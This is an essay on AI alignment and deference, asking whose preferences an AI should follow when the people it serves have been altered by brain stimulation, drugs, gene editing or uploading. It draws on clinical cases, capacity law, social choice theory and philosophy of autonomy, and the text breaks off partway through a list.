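# Whose preferences an AI should follow when the people it serves have been technologically modified

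## What deferring to a person involves

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people want or intend. Most approaches use human preferences at some point. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and the person may state it, show it by choosing, or reach it only after more thought. An AI defers to a person when it lets that person's preferences decide what it does, within limits such as refusing to help with serious harm. A travel assistant defers when it books the early flight because its user likes mornings, and a hypothetical system that ran a whole economy according to what its citizens want would also be deferring.

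Deference gets harder when technology has changed the person. Drugs, brain implants, gene edits and AI advisers can alter what people want or how they think. Emulation, which would run a person's mind as software, might one day change people more thoroughly than any of these. Here, a modified human is someone whose mind has been changed in one of these ways, and everyone else is an unmodified human. People disagree about where to draw the line, since strong coffee also alters the mind. If the change affected a person's preferences, an AI serving that person has to choose between following their earlier preferences, their current ones, or an improved set they have never held. Doctors faced a small-scale version of this problem in the early 2000s.

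### A patient with two settings

Deep brain stimulation treats movement disorders by sending current from a device in the chest to electrodes deep in the brain. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle, Temel and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had had such a device for three years when he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself, had run up serious debts and was no longer competent to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help, but adjusting the stimulator levelled his mood and restored his insight and judgement. After the adjustment, however, his Parkinson's symptoms grew so bad that he could not leave his bed.

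Doctors can often solve this problem. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a systematic review, lists weaker or slower stimulation, or a switch to a different contact on the electrode, as remedies for mania of this kind. But no setting let this man both move and think clearly. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explained in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had shrunk as his disease advanced.

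His two remaining options were to live in a nursing home, lucid but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself acceptably well. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors had him decide with the stimulation off, a state in which they considered him competent to make decisions about his treatment. He chose the ward and was admitted under a legal committal.

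The doctors followed the wish the man expressed while lucid, which was to live in the manic state, where no doctor would accept his consent. The philosopher Walter Glannon called this a paradox, because an autonomous decision takes away the patient's capacity to make the next one. Another philosopher, Felicitas Kraemer, suggested that the man might have felt more authentic under stimulation. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this reading is speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on the patient's own testimony. Readers can therefore learn from the case which decision the doctors acted on, but not which state the man felt to be his own.

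The two states do conflict openly in other patients. *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* (Schermer, 2011) mentions reports of people who became manic under stimulation and refused to have the settings changed because they were not aware of their disturbed state. Schermer holds that doctors may intervene when an incompetent patient does severe harm to himself or others, provided the intervention is proportionate and nothing milder would work. Changing the settings can also restore the patient's competence, so that he can decide for himself what happens next. According to figures Schermer cites, 2 to 28 percent of patients develop mania or a milder form of it after the treatment, though dilemmas as stark as the Dutch one seem to be rare.

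An AI that manages such a man's money could be in the same position as the doctors. Suppose that on Monday, unstimulated, he tells it to block all large transfers, and on Friday, stimulated and manic, he orders it to lift the block. Both orders come from him, so the AI cannot choose between them just by following an instruction to defer to him.

### Where a test of competence runs out

A doctor would start by asking whether the man has decision-making capacity. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes how capacity is assessed in England and Wales under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The law presumes that people over 16 have capacity. If someone challenges this, an assessor asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If not, the assessor asks whether an impairment of the mind or brain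 is the cause. The test covers one decision at a time, and a person either has capacity for that decision or does not. A manic man might therefore lack capacity for taking out a large loan but have it for choosing his lunch.

An AI could borrow this test, and Friday's order would probably fail it. But the test helps only with some modifications. Meier and D'Sa point out that a stimulator can change whether a patient has capacity, as it did with the Dutch patient, or leave capacity intact and change what the patient decides. They illustrate the second case with an invented patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer and passes the legal test whether her stimulator is on or off. With it on, her mood is low and she is unwilling to face a demanding operation that might remove the cancer. She leans towards a simpler one that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer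 in place. With it off, she feels more confident about the demanding operation.

Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors ask such patients the question twice, once in each state, and treat matching answers as free of the device's influence. They offer five strategies for answers that differ, but someone still has to choose among them, and the legal test doesn't help with that choice.

Switching the device off doesn't bring back an unmodified Ruth either. Most of the effect fades within hours, but scar tissue around the electrodes remains, and there may be small long-term changes in the brain. Ruth's disease has also been changing her brain all along. Her "off" answer therefore comes from a treated and diseased brain, and no doctor can consult Ruth as she was before the illness and the implant.

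### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Choosing between Ruth's two answers is one of several choices that the designer of a deferential AI must make. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, groups these choices into standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is about whose views the AI considers. Measurement is how the AI finds out what each of those people wants. Aggregation is how it combines their answers into one course of action, including how much weight each person gets.

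Baum writes about AI that follows the ethical views of a whole society, but the same choices come up for preferences of any kind. Even a system with a single user involves them, because its designer has given standing only to that user. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. It may drive fast to suit them, which exposes other people to more pollution.

Some designers would rather not make such choices, perhaps because they feel programmers have no right to impose their ethics on everyone else, or simply because they don't want to wrestle with ethics. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), reflects the worry about imposing ethics. Under CEV, an AI would act on the preferences humanity would share if people were better informed and thought more clearly.

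Baum replies that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover. The result depends on whose views count, how they are measured and how they are combined, and some of the possible results could be catastrophic. The designer cannot leave the AI to settle these questions, because the answers determine how the AI would settle them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men, who already had it, voted to extend it. A designer therefore has to choose a starting point and defend it, though the argument does not make every starting point equally arbitrary.

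Which of these choices is difficult depends on the modification. For the Dutch patient, standing and aggregation cause little trouble, because nobody doubts that he counts and his treatment is largely his own affair. Measurement is harder, because a system could take his wishes from the stimulated state, the unstimulated state, or the years before he fell ill. It could also try to work out what he would want if he were both clear-headed and mobile, a condition that no setting of his device could produce.

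Unmodified people present a milder version of this problem. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from minus 6 percent to infinity, and much of the spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured them. If the choice of method can change the results this much in unmodified people, a designer cannot treat it as a technical detail in people whose answers depend on a switch.

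The first question about an upload, a person's mind running as software, is whether it has standing, meaning a claim on the AI's service. Suppose Anna has her brain emulated, her body then dies, and the AI that served her now receives instructions from the software. The upload may state its wishes with perfect clarity and still have no such claim, so measuring its wishes better will not settle the question. Whether it has a claim depends partly on whether it is still Anna, which philosophers dispute.

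Standing can affect whether some modified humans ever exist. Baum considers a very powerful AI that acts on humanity's CEV, and notes that humanity may prefer to stay as it is. In a 2016 American poll, majorities opposed a range of enhancement technologies. If the AI counted only present humans, "posthumans" (people whom technology has changed far beyond the present human range) might never exist. If the designer gave posthumans standing from the outset, the AI would weigh their wish to exist against others' wish to remain human.

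Uploads would disturb aggregation too, because software is easy to copy. Imagine three people choosing among plans A, B and C:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | A | B | C |
| Yara | B | C | A |
| Zoe | C | A | B |

By majority vote A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no plan wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Suppose Zoe is an upload who makes two copies of herself, each with a vote. Plan C then beats B by three votes to two and A by four to one, although nobody has changed their mind. Baum raises this problem for copied AIs and sees a dilemma. Giving every copy an equal vote could drown out everyone else, but it would arguably be unjust to disenfranchise a group merely because it would win.

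Advice from an AI creates another problem for aggregation. A voter who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure and adopts its suggestion is still one person with one vote and a clear opinion. But if ten million voters adopt the same suggestion from the same system, a tally of their preferences partly counts that system's output ten million times. One justification Baum discusses for consulting a crowd is that many people contribute their own insights. That justification weakens as more of the insights come from a single source. The advice also creates a measurement problem, since it may have changed what the voter wants.

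Designers do not always notice when they are aggregating people's views. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to combine views implicitly or indirectly. An unexamined rule for combining them is also open to abuse. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which summarises later work by Seth Baum, warns that people could bias an AI that aggregates people's values by altering the society it learns from, through fertility policy or even genocide. Copying uploads or changing large numbers of minds would give them more ways to do this.

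### The modifications that exist in 2026

Medication is the most familiar technological modification, and it can change what people want as well as how they feel. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes a successful businessman, aged 56, who developed reckless generosity while taking ropinirole, a drug that mimics dopamine. Over four years he gave his massage therapist an estimated 2.9 million Swiss francs. She had pressed him for the money, and he found his own behaviour inexplicable. The generosity persisted for five months after he stopped taking the drug, so an AI could not have learned his drug-free wishes by waiting a few days.

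Brain stimulation is an accepted treatment for Parkinson's disease, tremor and dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. Researchers are testing it for depression and other psychiatric conditions. The newest devices are adaptive, delivering current only when brain signals indicate a need. Doctors in Amsterdam treated a patient with one in January 2025. SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025) describes this as the first use of the method anywhere outside a study. Such a device makes it harder to distinguish the on and off states that Meier and D'Sa want doctors to compare. Richter discusses a hypothetical version for depression that has no information about the wearer's surroundings and so might treat sadness at a funeral as a symptom.

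Regulators first approved a treatment based on the CRISPR gene-editing method in late 2023. It treats inherited blood disorders by editing a patient's blood-forming cells. Edits that aim at temperament or intelligence remain hypothetical. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. If somebody edited an embryo to shape the future person's temperament, that person would have no earlier preferences for an AI to defer to.

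People already routinely use chatbots to draft letters, plan work and talk through personal decisions. Some medical devices also use AI. Richter describes implants for people paralysed by motor neurone disease, in which machine learning helps select the letters of the messages they want to send. Richter thinks this increases the patient's autonomy, because the system responds to the patient's input and does not choose the message.

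Brain emulation exists only in rudimentary form, for very small brains. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in the 1980s. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simplified simulation built on that diagram correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Nobody has uploaded a person, so every claim about how an AI should treat uploads rests on argument and thought experiment.

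### What developers' published rules ask for

Commercial AI systems therefore already serve people who take medication, have implants or rely heavily on AI. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI says it aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". In a post from the same year, it added that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them to serve an agenda. They should also clarify users' assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate.

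In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the *Model Spec* and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. It does not want them to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. It justifies this arrangement by the value it places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

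Anthropic uses a long document about character and values in training Claude. *Claude's new constitution* describes this document as an account of the kind of entity Anthropic would like Claude to be, and says Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also allows for specialised models that it does not fully fit, which might include a model built to run inside a medical device.

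Principles this general do not decide between Monday's order and Friday's. Both come from the user, so they rank equally in OpenAI's chain of command. The safety proviso gives a system some reason to hesitate over a manic man's transfers, because he could ruin himself. It gives no reason to prefer one of Ruth's answers, since she is competent in both states and either operation is a reasonable choice. To help Ruth make her own best decision, a system would first have to decide in which of her two moods to consult her.

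## Counting everyone's current preferences equally

Ruth's AI could follow whatever she wants when the decision is due, without asking what put her in that mood. Applying this rule to everyone is the simplest answer to whose preferences should count. The AI gives each person's current preferences equal weight, whether a drug, an implant or an ordinary upbringing shaped their mind, so nobody has to assess a person's mind before the AI serves them.

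"The same weight" needs a definition because people's preferences have no common scale. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers. Multiplying all the numbers by ten changes none of the person's choices. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the strength of a preference therefore has meaning only relative to the same person's other preferences. An AI that adds up different people's preferences must first rescale them. One simple method sets each person's favourite option to 1 and their least favourite to 0.

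Suppose Ines, Jo and Karl are choosing between a new library and a swimming pool, and Karl then takes a drug that makes him feel everything ten times as strongly:

| | Library | Pool | Library, rescaled | Pool, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Jo | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Karl | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Karl on the drug | 30 | 70 | 0 | 1 |

With the raw numbers, the library wins 15 to 11 before Karl takes the drug, and the pool wins 74 to 42 afterwards. With the rescaled numbers, the library wins 2 to 1 both times, so Karl gains nothing by intensifying his feelings.

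Shulman and Bostrom see problems with rules of this kind. Such rules leave out the emotional signs people ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something, even though Karl may really care more now. They may also give a digital thermostat as much weight as Ines. To exclude thermostats, a designer needs some account of which beings count, and most accounts begin with moral status.

### Where a mind came from

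*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) uses the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition of moral status. A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are permissible or impermissible for its own sake. A rock, for example, has no moral status. Philosophers often link moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and to sapience, a group of abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons.

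Bostrom and Yudkowsky then propose two principles. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material their minds run on. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

The argument for the first principle is an analogy with racism: whether a mind runs on silicon or neurons matters no more in itself than skin colour does. Bostrom (2001) had already attacked "carbon-chauvinism" on the same grounds in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*. The principle leaves open whether a computer could be conscious. It would protect Anna's upload only if the software had the experiences that Anna's brain had.

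Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the second principle by appealing to what most people believe about human births. Few people think that in vitro fertilisation or a carefully planned maternal diet lowers a child's moral status. Even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. The way a being comes about can matter indirectly, by changing what kind of mind it has. If a procedure caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child would have a different status from other children, but the same status as a child born without a brain through natural causes.

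Both principles compare beings whose minds are alike, and an enhancement normally makes a mind different, so applying them to an enhanced person takes some care. Suppose Mara takes a drug that lets her concentrate for ten hours at a stretch. She should be compared with Nell, an imaginary woman born with exactly the mind Mara now has. Nell has full moral status, as unusually attentive people do. Mara differs from her only in how she came to have that mind, so Mara has full moral status too.

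As stated, the second principle covers only how a being came into existence, and Mara came into existence in the usual way, so the argument has to extend the principle to how her mind reached its present state. The extension seems reasonable, since it is hard to see why a cause that makes no difference before birth should make a difference when someone is forty.

The same comparison applies to the Dutch patient with the stimulator. He has the same moral status as a man with the same mania and no device. But doctors do not let every manic patient do as he likes, so by this comparison the Dutch patient is entitled to the same treatment as the other man, including any restrictions.

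If Mara's enhancement took her beyond any natural mind, there would be no plausible Nell. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that sentience and the sapience of a normal adult are enough for full moral status, so Mara would not lose hers by becoming cleverer. Whether enhancement could give her a higher status than everyone else, and so more weight, is a separate dispute.

### Dignity after enhancement

Some opponents of enhancement fear that extending full status to people like Mara would weaken everyone else's. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that all human beings share an essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that gives them a higher status than the rest of nature. He warns that giving up this idea would be dangerous.

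*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies by separating two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, in particular a right to a basic level of respect, or excellence of character, which people already have to very different degrees. Bostrom argues that posthumans could have both. Counting preferences equally requires only moral status, which on his account does not lie in "our pedigree or our causal origin". He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already regard people who read, drive cars and live in cities as posthuman, and that these changes have not taken away anyone's moral status.

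Bostrom also denies that respect is in fixed supply. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, and he sees no evidence that such extensions must lower anyone else's status. That reply works well for basic respect but less well for deference. If a thousand people have an equal say in what an AI does and another thousand join them, each original member's share of the decision halves, even if the newcomers are entitled to theirs.

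Other critics, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, predicted that posthumans might see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first. Bostrom expects a continuum of differently modified people rather than two distinct camps. He adds that the tallest ninety percent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but that well-organised societies prevent such attacks. He treats a being capable of taking over the planet as a separate case, and says its creator would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations. His defence of equality therefore assumes that institutions can still restrain the people it covers.

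### From moral status to a say

None of this yet shows that an AI should defer to a being's preferences. Moral status obliges others to take a being's interests into account, but it does not by itself oblige them to do what the being wants. A baby has moral status, and so does a man with advanced dementia, but nobody thinks an AI should let the baby decide what medicine to take.

The argument for equal deference therefore needs a second premise:

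1. A modified human has the same moral status as an unmodified human with the same kind of mind.
2. If people have equal moral status and each is able to make a certain decision, an AI should give their preferences about it equal weight.
3. So an AI should give a modified human's preferences the same weight as anyone else's, provided the person is able to make the decision.

An analogy with democracy can support the second premise. In an election, a voter who has read every manifesto and a voter who copies her father get one vote each. Officials do not examine how either of them reached her opinion, partly because the power to do so would be easy to abuse. An AI that served millions of people and ranked them by the quality of their minds would hold the same power on a larger scale.

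But the premise covers only people who are able to decide, so the AI needs a way to recognise them.

### What the capacity test asks

English law offers a model. The four abilities in the capacity test that Meier and D'Sa describe, such as weighing the relevant information, come from section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call the test "functional" because it concerns whether a person can make a decision, regardless of how their mind was formed. An assessor must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before finding them incapable, and may not base that finding merely on an unwise decision or on the person's condition or appearance. An implant alone would therefore not prove incapacity.

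Causes matter only for the assessor's question about impairment, which the notes call the "diagnostic" test. Psychiatric illness, brain damage and a toxic state of confusion can all qualify, whether or not the disturbance is temporary. A disturbance caused by a device would presumably count in the same way as one caused by an illness.

The test is also pass or fail. If a drug sharpened Mara's ability to weigh information, she would have no more authority over her own affairs than her neighbour has over his. This fits equal counting well, since everyone who passes is able to decide and is treated alike.

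The Act did not govern the Dutch patient, but its rules would treat his two states differently. The choice he made while competent and unstimulated would stand even if others thought it unwise to choose a life of mania. With the stimulation on, if he could not weigh the information relevant to his treatment, someone else would have to decide in his best interests. That person would have to consider whether he was likely to regain capacity, as well as his past and present wishes, especially any relevant written statement he made while he had capacity.

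In his case the doctors could restore it by adjusting the device. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, calls a change reversible in a "full-blooded" sense when someone can control, at least to some extent, whether and when the earlier state returns. He argues that because brain stimulation is reversible in this sense, it gives patients repeated chances to make decisions about their treatment, unlike surgery that destroys brain tissue. An AI that managed the man's money could use this reversibility by holding Friday's order to lift the block on transfers until he had considered it without stimulation.

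The man would keep the same moral status while manic, but he would temporarily lose authority over some decisions. The decision-maker would still have to consider his present wishes, along with other factors, and involve him as far as was reasonably practicable, but his wishes would no longer settle the matter. According to the explanatory notes, a best-interests decision is not an attempt to guess what the person would have chosen, and no single factor takes priority over the others.

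Ruth's case is harder because she passes the test in both states. Under equal counting, the AI should follow the answer she gives when the decision has to be made. This settles the matter, but it means that whoever schedules the appointment or sets her stimulator could determine which operation she has. A defender might accept this because unmodified people also choose differently when they are tired or in pain, and others still take their decisions at face value.

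### Schooling, coffee and illness

That reply depends on treating a stimulator like any other influence on mood. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. In an Oxford seminar, he defended a broader "parity principle", under which the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant and what matters is how the change affects the person.

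Preferences also change in ordinary life. School changes what children want to become, coffee changes how long people are willing to work, and a serious illness can reorder a patient's priorities within weeks. If an AI would follow the preferences of a woman who became ambitious because of boarding school, it needs a reason to discount those of a woman who became ambitious because of a pill.

*Against Strong Ethical Parity* (Heinrichs 2017) compares two versions of the ethical parity principle, both formulated by Levy. The strong version rests on the idea that the mind extends beyond the skull into things people think with, such as notebooks. Levy held that altering those things is therefore ethically on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal. On the weak version, they are on a par only to the extent that our reasons for worrying about a change to the brain also apply to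 the change outside it.

Heinrichs rejects the strong version. He argues that it relies on the hidden premise that everything contributing to a mind's workings has the same moral value. His example is Otto, a character in a well-known thought experiment who depends on a notebook. The strong version seems to imply that taking the notebook is as bad as destroying the part of Otto's brain that lets him remember to use it. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

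Counting everyone's current preferences equally does not require the strong version. Heinrichs himself agrees with Levy that how a change reaches the mind should not determine how much it concerns us. The weak version is already a useful check on anyone who wants to discount a modified person's preferences. A critic who discounts an implant's effects because the wearer did not choose them would have to treat the effects of a child's first language and parents' religion the same way, since children do not choose those either. A critic who objects that the implant serves a company's interests would have to raise the same objection to advertising.

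Consistency alone does not favour equal counting, because someone who accepts these comparisons could conclude that an AI should discount preferences that come from advertising as well as those from implants. Defenders of equal counting prefer to discount neither. Their best reason is that unchosen and self-interested influences are so common that an AI which discounted every preference they shaped would have few left to follow.

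Levy's critics Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think the means do matter, because direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so produce states over which the person has less control. Buller (2025), in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, finds a similar assumption behind public alarm about neurotechnology, that persuasion works through a person's rational autonomy and direct intervention does not. If Bublitz and Merkel are right, a designer has a reason to count only preferences formed in the right way.

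There is a further argument for equal counting when people modify themselves on purpose. The philosopher David DeGrazia describes some enhancement as self-creation. On his view, a woman who takes an antidepressant to become more confident may be shaping her true self rather than betraying it, as someone else might through psychotherapy, provided the project is her own. An AI that discounted her new preferences would be favoring the ones she had deliberately changed.

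This argument does not help the Swiss businessman whose Parkinson's drug made him recklessly generous, because he never set out to become generous. An AI that counted his current preferences could have refused the transfers to his massage therapist only if he failed a capacity test or a separate rule against exploitation applied. He might well have passed the test, because the Act protects unwise decisions. Anyone who finds it intolerable for an AI to help him give away a fortune has a reason to consider alternatives to equal counting.

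### How people regard modified humans

Equal counting would be easier to introduce if people already saw modified humans as equals. The evidence on whether they do is thin, and much of it concerns related questions. *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* reports three studies of public attitudes to mixing human and animal tissue. In the first, participants believed that a person's moral status stays the same after receiving an animal organ. This suggests people can accept quite strange changes to a body, but these transplants do not change the recipient's preferences.

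Changes to the mind may provoke a different reaction. In experiments published in 2019, Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary found that people saw users of cognitive enhancements as less human and more like robots when the products took them beyond normal ability, but not when the same products restored a lost ability. If the finding holds more widely, patients like Ruth would face less prejudice than Mara.

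Researchers have mostly studied attitudes toward uploading as a technology. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that people familiar with science fiction approved of mind uploading more, while people more prone to sexual disgust condemned it more. Disapproval of uploading does not show how someone would treat an existing upload, just as a person can oppose cloning without despising a clone. The 2016 American poll in which majorities opposed several enhancements has the same limitation.

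Even clear evidence that people regard one another unequally would not refute the view that their preferences should count equally. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's analogy with racism, this unequal regard might be a prejudice that designers should keep out of their systems.

### Rewarding whoever can alter minds

Rescaling stops Karl from gaining by intensifying his own wish for a pool, but not from slipping Ines and Jo a different drug that makes them want a pool too. The rescaled score would then be 3 to 0 for the pool, and an AI that counted everyone's current preferences equally would build it. Similarly, a company that sold brain implants could use them to give millions of customers preferences that suited the company.

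Making new minds could be even more effective. Shulman and Bostrom discuss how people might win elections by creating "voting-clones" of themselves. Someone could also design minds that want only things that are very easy to provide, or minds that reliably support their maker's privileges. Shulman and Bostrom compare this last possibility with raising children. Parents routinely pass on their norms through education and conversation, but engineering a child's dispositions before birth would be more controversial because it bypasses the child's own mind.

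Defenders of equal counting can reply that whoever alters people's preferences should be punished, but the altered people should still count equally. Opponents of cloning already take this position when they would ban the procedure but treat any cloned child as an equal. On this view, a court should fine or imprison Karl and offer Ines and Jo a way to reverse the drug's effects. Until they accept, the AI should keep serving them as they are, because they did nothing wrong and taking away their say would harm them again.

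Discounting altered people's preferences would also give Karl another way to influence the outcome. If drugged preferences counted for less, he would not need a drug that made Ines and Jo want a pool. He could weaken their two votes for the library with any drug that detectably changed their preferences. Counting everyone equally prevents him from doing this.

Restricting the creation of new minds can solve part of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably respond by restricting reproduction, for example by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. They might also make anyone who duplicated themselves share their vote with the duplicates, a proposal that is part of the dispute over what copies inherit. Bostrom's 2001 principles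 similarly hold that existing people's interests should guide the creation of new beings, and that nobody should create beings whom they expect to harm those interests. All of these measures except vote-sharing limit how many minds someone may make, without changing how much each mind counts once it exists.

Punishment, however, depends on somebody wanting to punish. Ines and Jo now want the pool, so they may be grateful to Karl, refuse the antidote and ask for his release. An AI that counts current preferences must count those wishes too. If Karl had altered most of the town, the majority could pardon him and legalise the drug. A defender of equal counting could stop any majority from repealing the ban on altering minds, as constitutions do with some rights, and an AI's deference can be limited in the same way. But whoever writes the ban must decide which ways of changing a mind are wrong,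 a decision the designer hoped to avoid by counting everyone's preferences equally.

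## Counting only preferences formed in the right way

Karl's drug seems wrong because the wish for a pool came from Karl and not from Ines or Jo. An AI could therefore follow only people's own preferences and set aside any that somebody else, or a device, has put into them. Philosophers call a preference authentic when it is the person's own, but they disagree about what makes it so. Some look at how it fits with the rest of the person's mind now, and others at how the person came to have it.

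Most of this work concerns autonomy (self-government) or moral responsibility. To apply it to deference, a designer must also assume that an AI should follow a person's preferences because doing so lets the person run their own life. On that assumption, an AI that obeys Jo's wish for a pool is serving Karl if the wish is really his.

### Wanting to want

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette, which Frankfurt called a first-order desire, and also want to be rid of the craving, which he called a second-order desire. He gave most weight to the "second-order volition", which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains how this differs from other second-order desires, using his example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might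 want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients, without wanting to act on it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. In a phrase that Rostbøll quotes, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". A willing addict is content with his craving, so on this view he governs himself even if he could never have resisted it. Frankfurt calls an addict a "wanton" if he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

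*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) discusses a 70-year-old man whose stimulator for Parkinson's disease made him insist on sexual gratification from his partner. Once satisfied, he returned to his normal self and had to face that he could not control urges he did not want. Frankfurt's test fits this case well. An AI that used it would treat the urges as foreign to him and could help him avoid acting on them.

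The test is also fairly easy to apply, because the AI can ask about the person's present attitudes and doesn't need to know the person's history. Frankfurt thought this history was irrelevant to moral responsibility. In a passage quoted by Mele (2025) in *Moral Responsibility*, he says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

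Suppose, though, that Karl improves his drug so that it makes Jo want a pool and also want to be moved by that wish. Jo now passes Frankfurt's test, and if the drug adjusts enough of her other attitudes, the new wish will fit the rest of her mind too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general objection that manipulation can taint people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Checking the second-order want against a third-order one doesn't solve this, because the same problem arises for the third-order want and for every want above it.

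A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Jo now has no other self for the AI to serve. That may be true, but the AI would then build Karl's pool, which is the result that made equal counting look bad.

### Learning how a preference arose

The philosopher John Christman looks at the preference's history instead. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes the first version of Christman's test. Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. She must also have been minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing can have inhibited her self-reflection at the time.

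In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, Christman admits two remaining problems. First, what somebody would have done in an imagined situation can depend on irrelevant accidents. Second, a person can love playing the piano while hating the way her teacher taught her.

Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* handles the pianist better, because its test is whether the person would disavow the trait itself on learning how it arose. His example is a woman devoted to revolutionary activity only because she was kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The pianist would not disavow her playing. Someone with a strict upbringing may likewise think her parents went too far and still accept how she turned out.

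Christman says people disavow a trait when they are alienated from it, meaning that they feel constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and want to reject it. He prefers this test to Frankfurt's idea of identifying with a desire, because merely admitting that a trait is part of you seems too little for autonomy, and wholehearted endorsement is too much to ask of people with ordinary inner conflicts. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) finds the same problem in Christman's test, which shifts between mild and deep alienation. If only deep alienation disqualifies a preference, the test accepts many preferences that make the people who hold them quite uneasy. If any alienation disqualifies a preference, the test is about as demanding as the one it replaced.

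An AI applying the historical test could have told the Swiss businessman on ropinirole, before each payment to the massage therapist, that drugs of this kind can cause reckless generosity, and asked whether he still wanted to send the money. He might have stopped. If he had said yes, the AI would have had to consider another of Christman's conditions, that the reflection itself be free of influences that guarantee its result, such as torture or drugs that prevent settled concentration.

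That condition ends the regress because it concerns the circumstances in which the person reflects and so requires no further layer of endorsement. It would also rule out preferences produced by Karl's improved drug. But the AI would have to guess what the businessman would have said with a clear head. It could not have found out quickly, because his generosity long outlasted the drug.

### Values implanted overnight

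Alfred Mele's best-known cases challenge both tests. In one, an exceptionally nice woman has worked hard to become the person she is. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele expects readers to feel that she is not morally responsible for her actions.

She would pass Frankfurt's test if the new values were well integrated and she was wholehearted about them. She might also pass Christman's, since a ruthless person who learns how she became ruthless may not mind. Christman could answer that the implant distorts her reflection by fixing its result. But then the implant disqualifies her new values, and her reaction to learning how she got them no longer matters.

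Mele proposes a condition that does not depend on the victim's opinion. A person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
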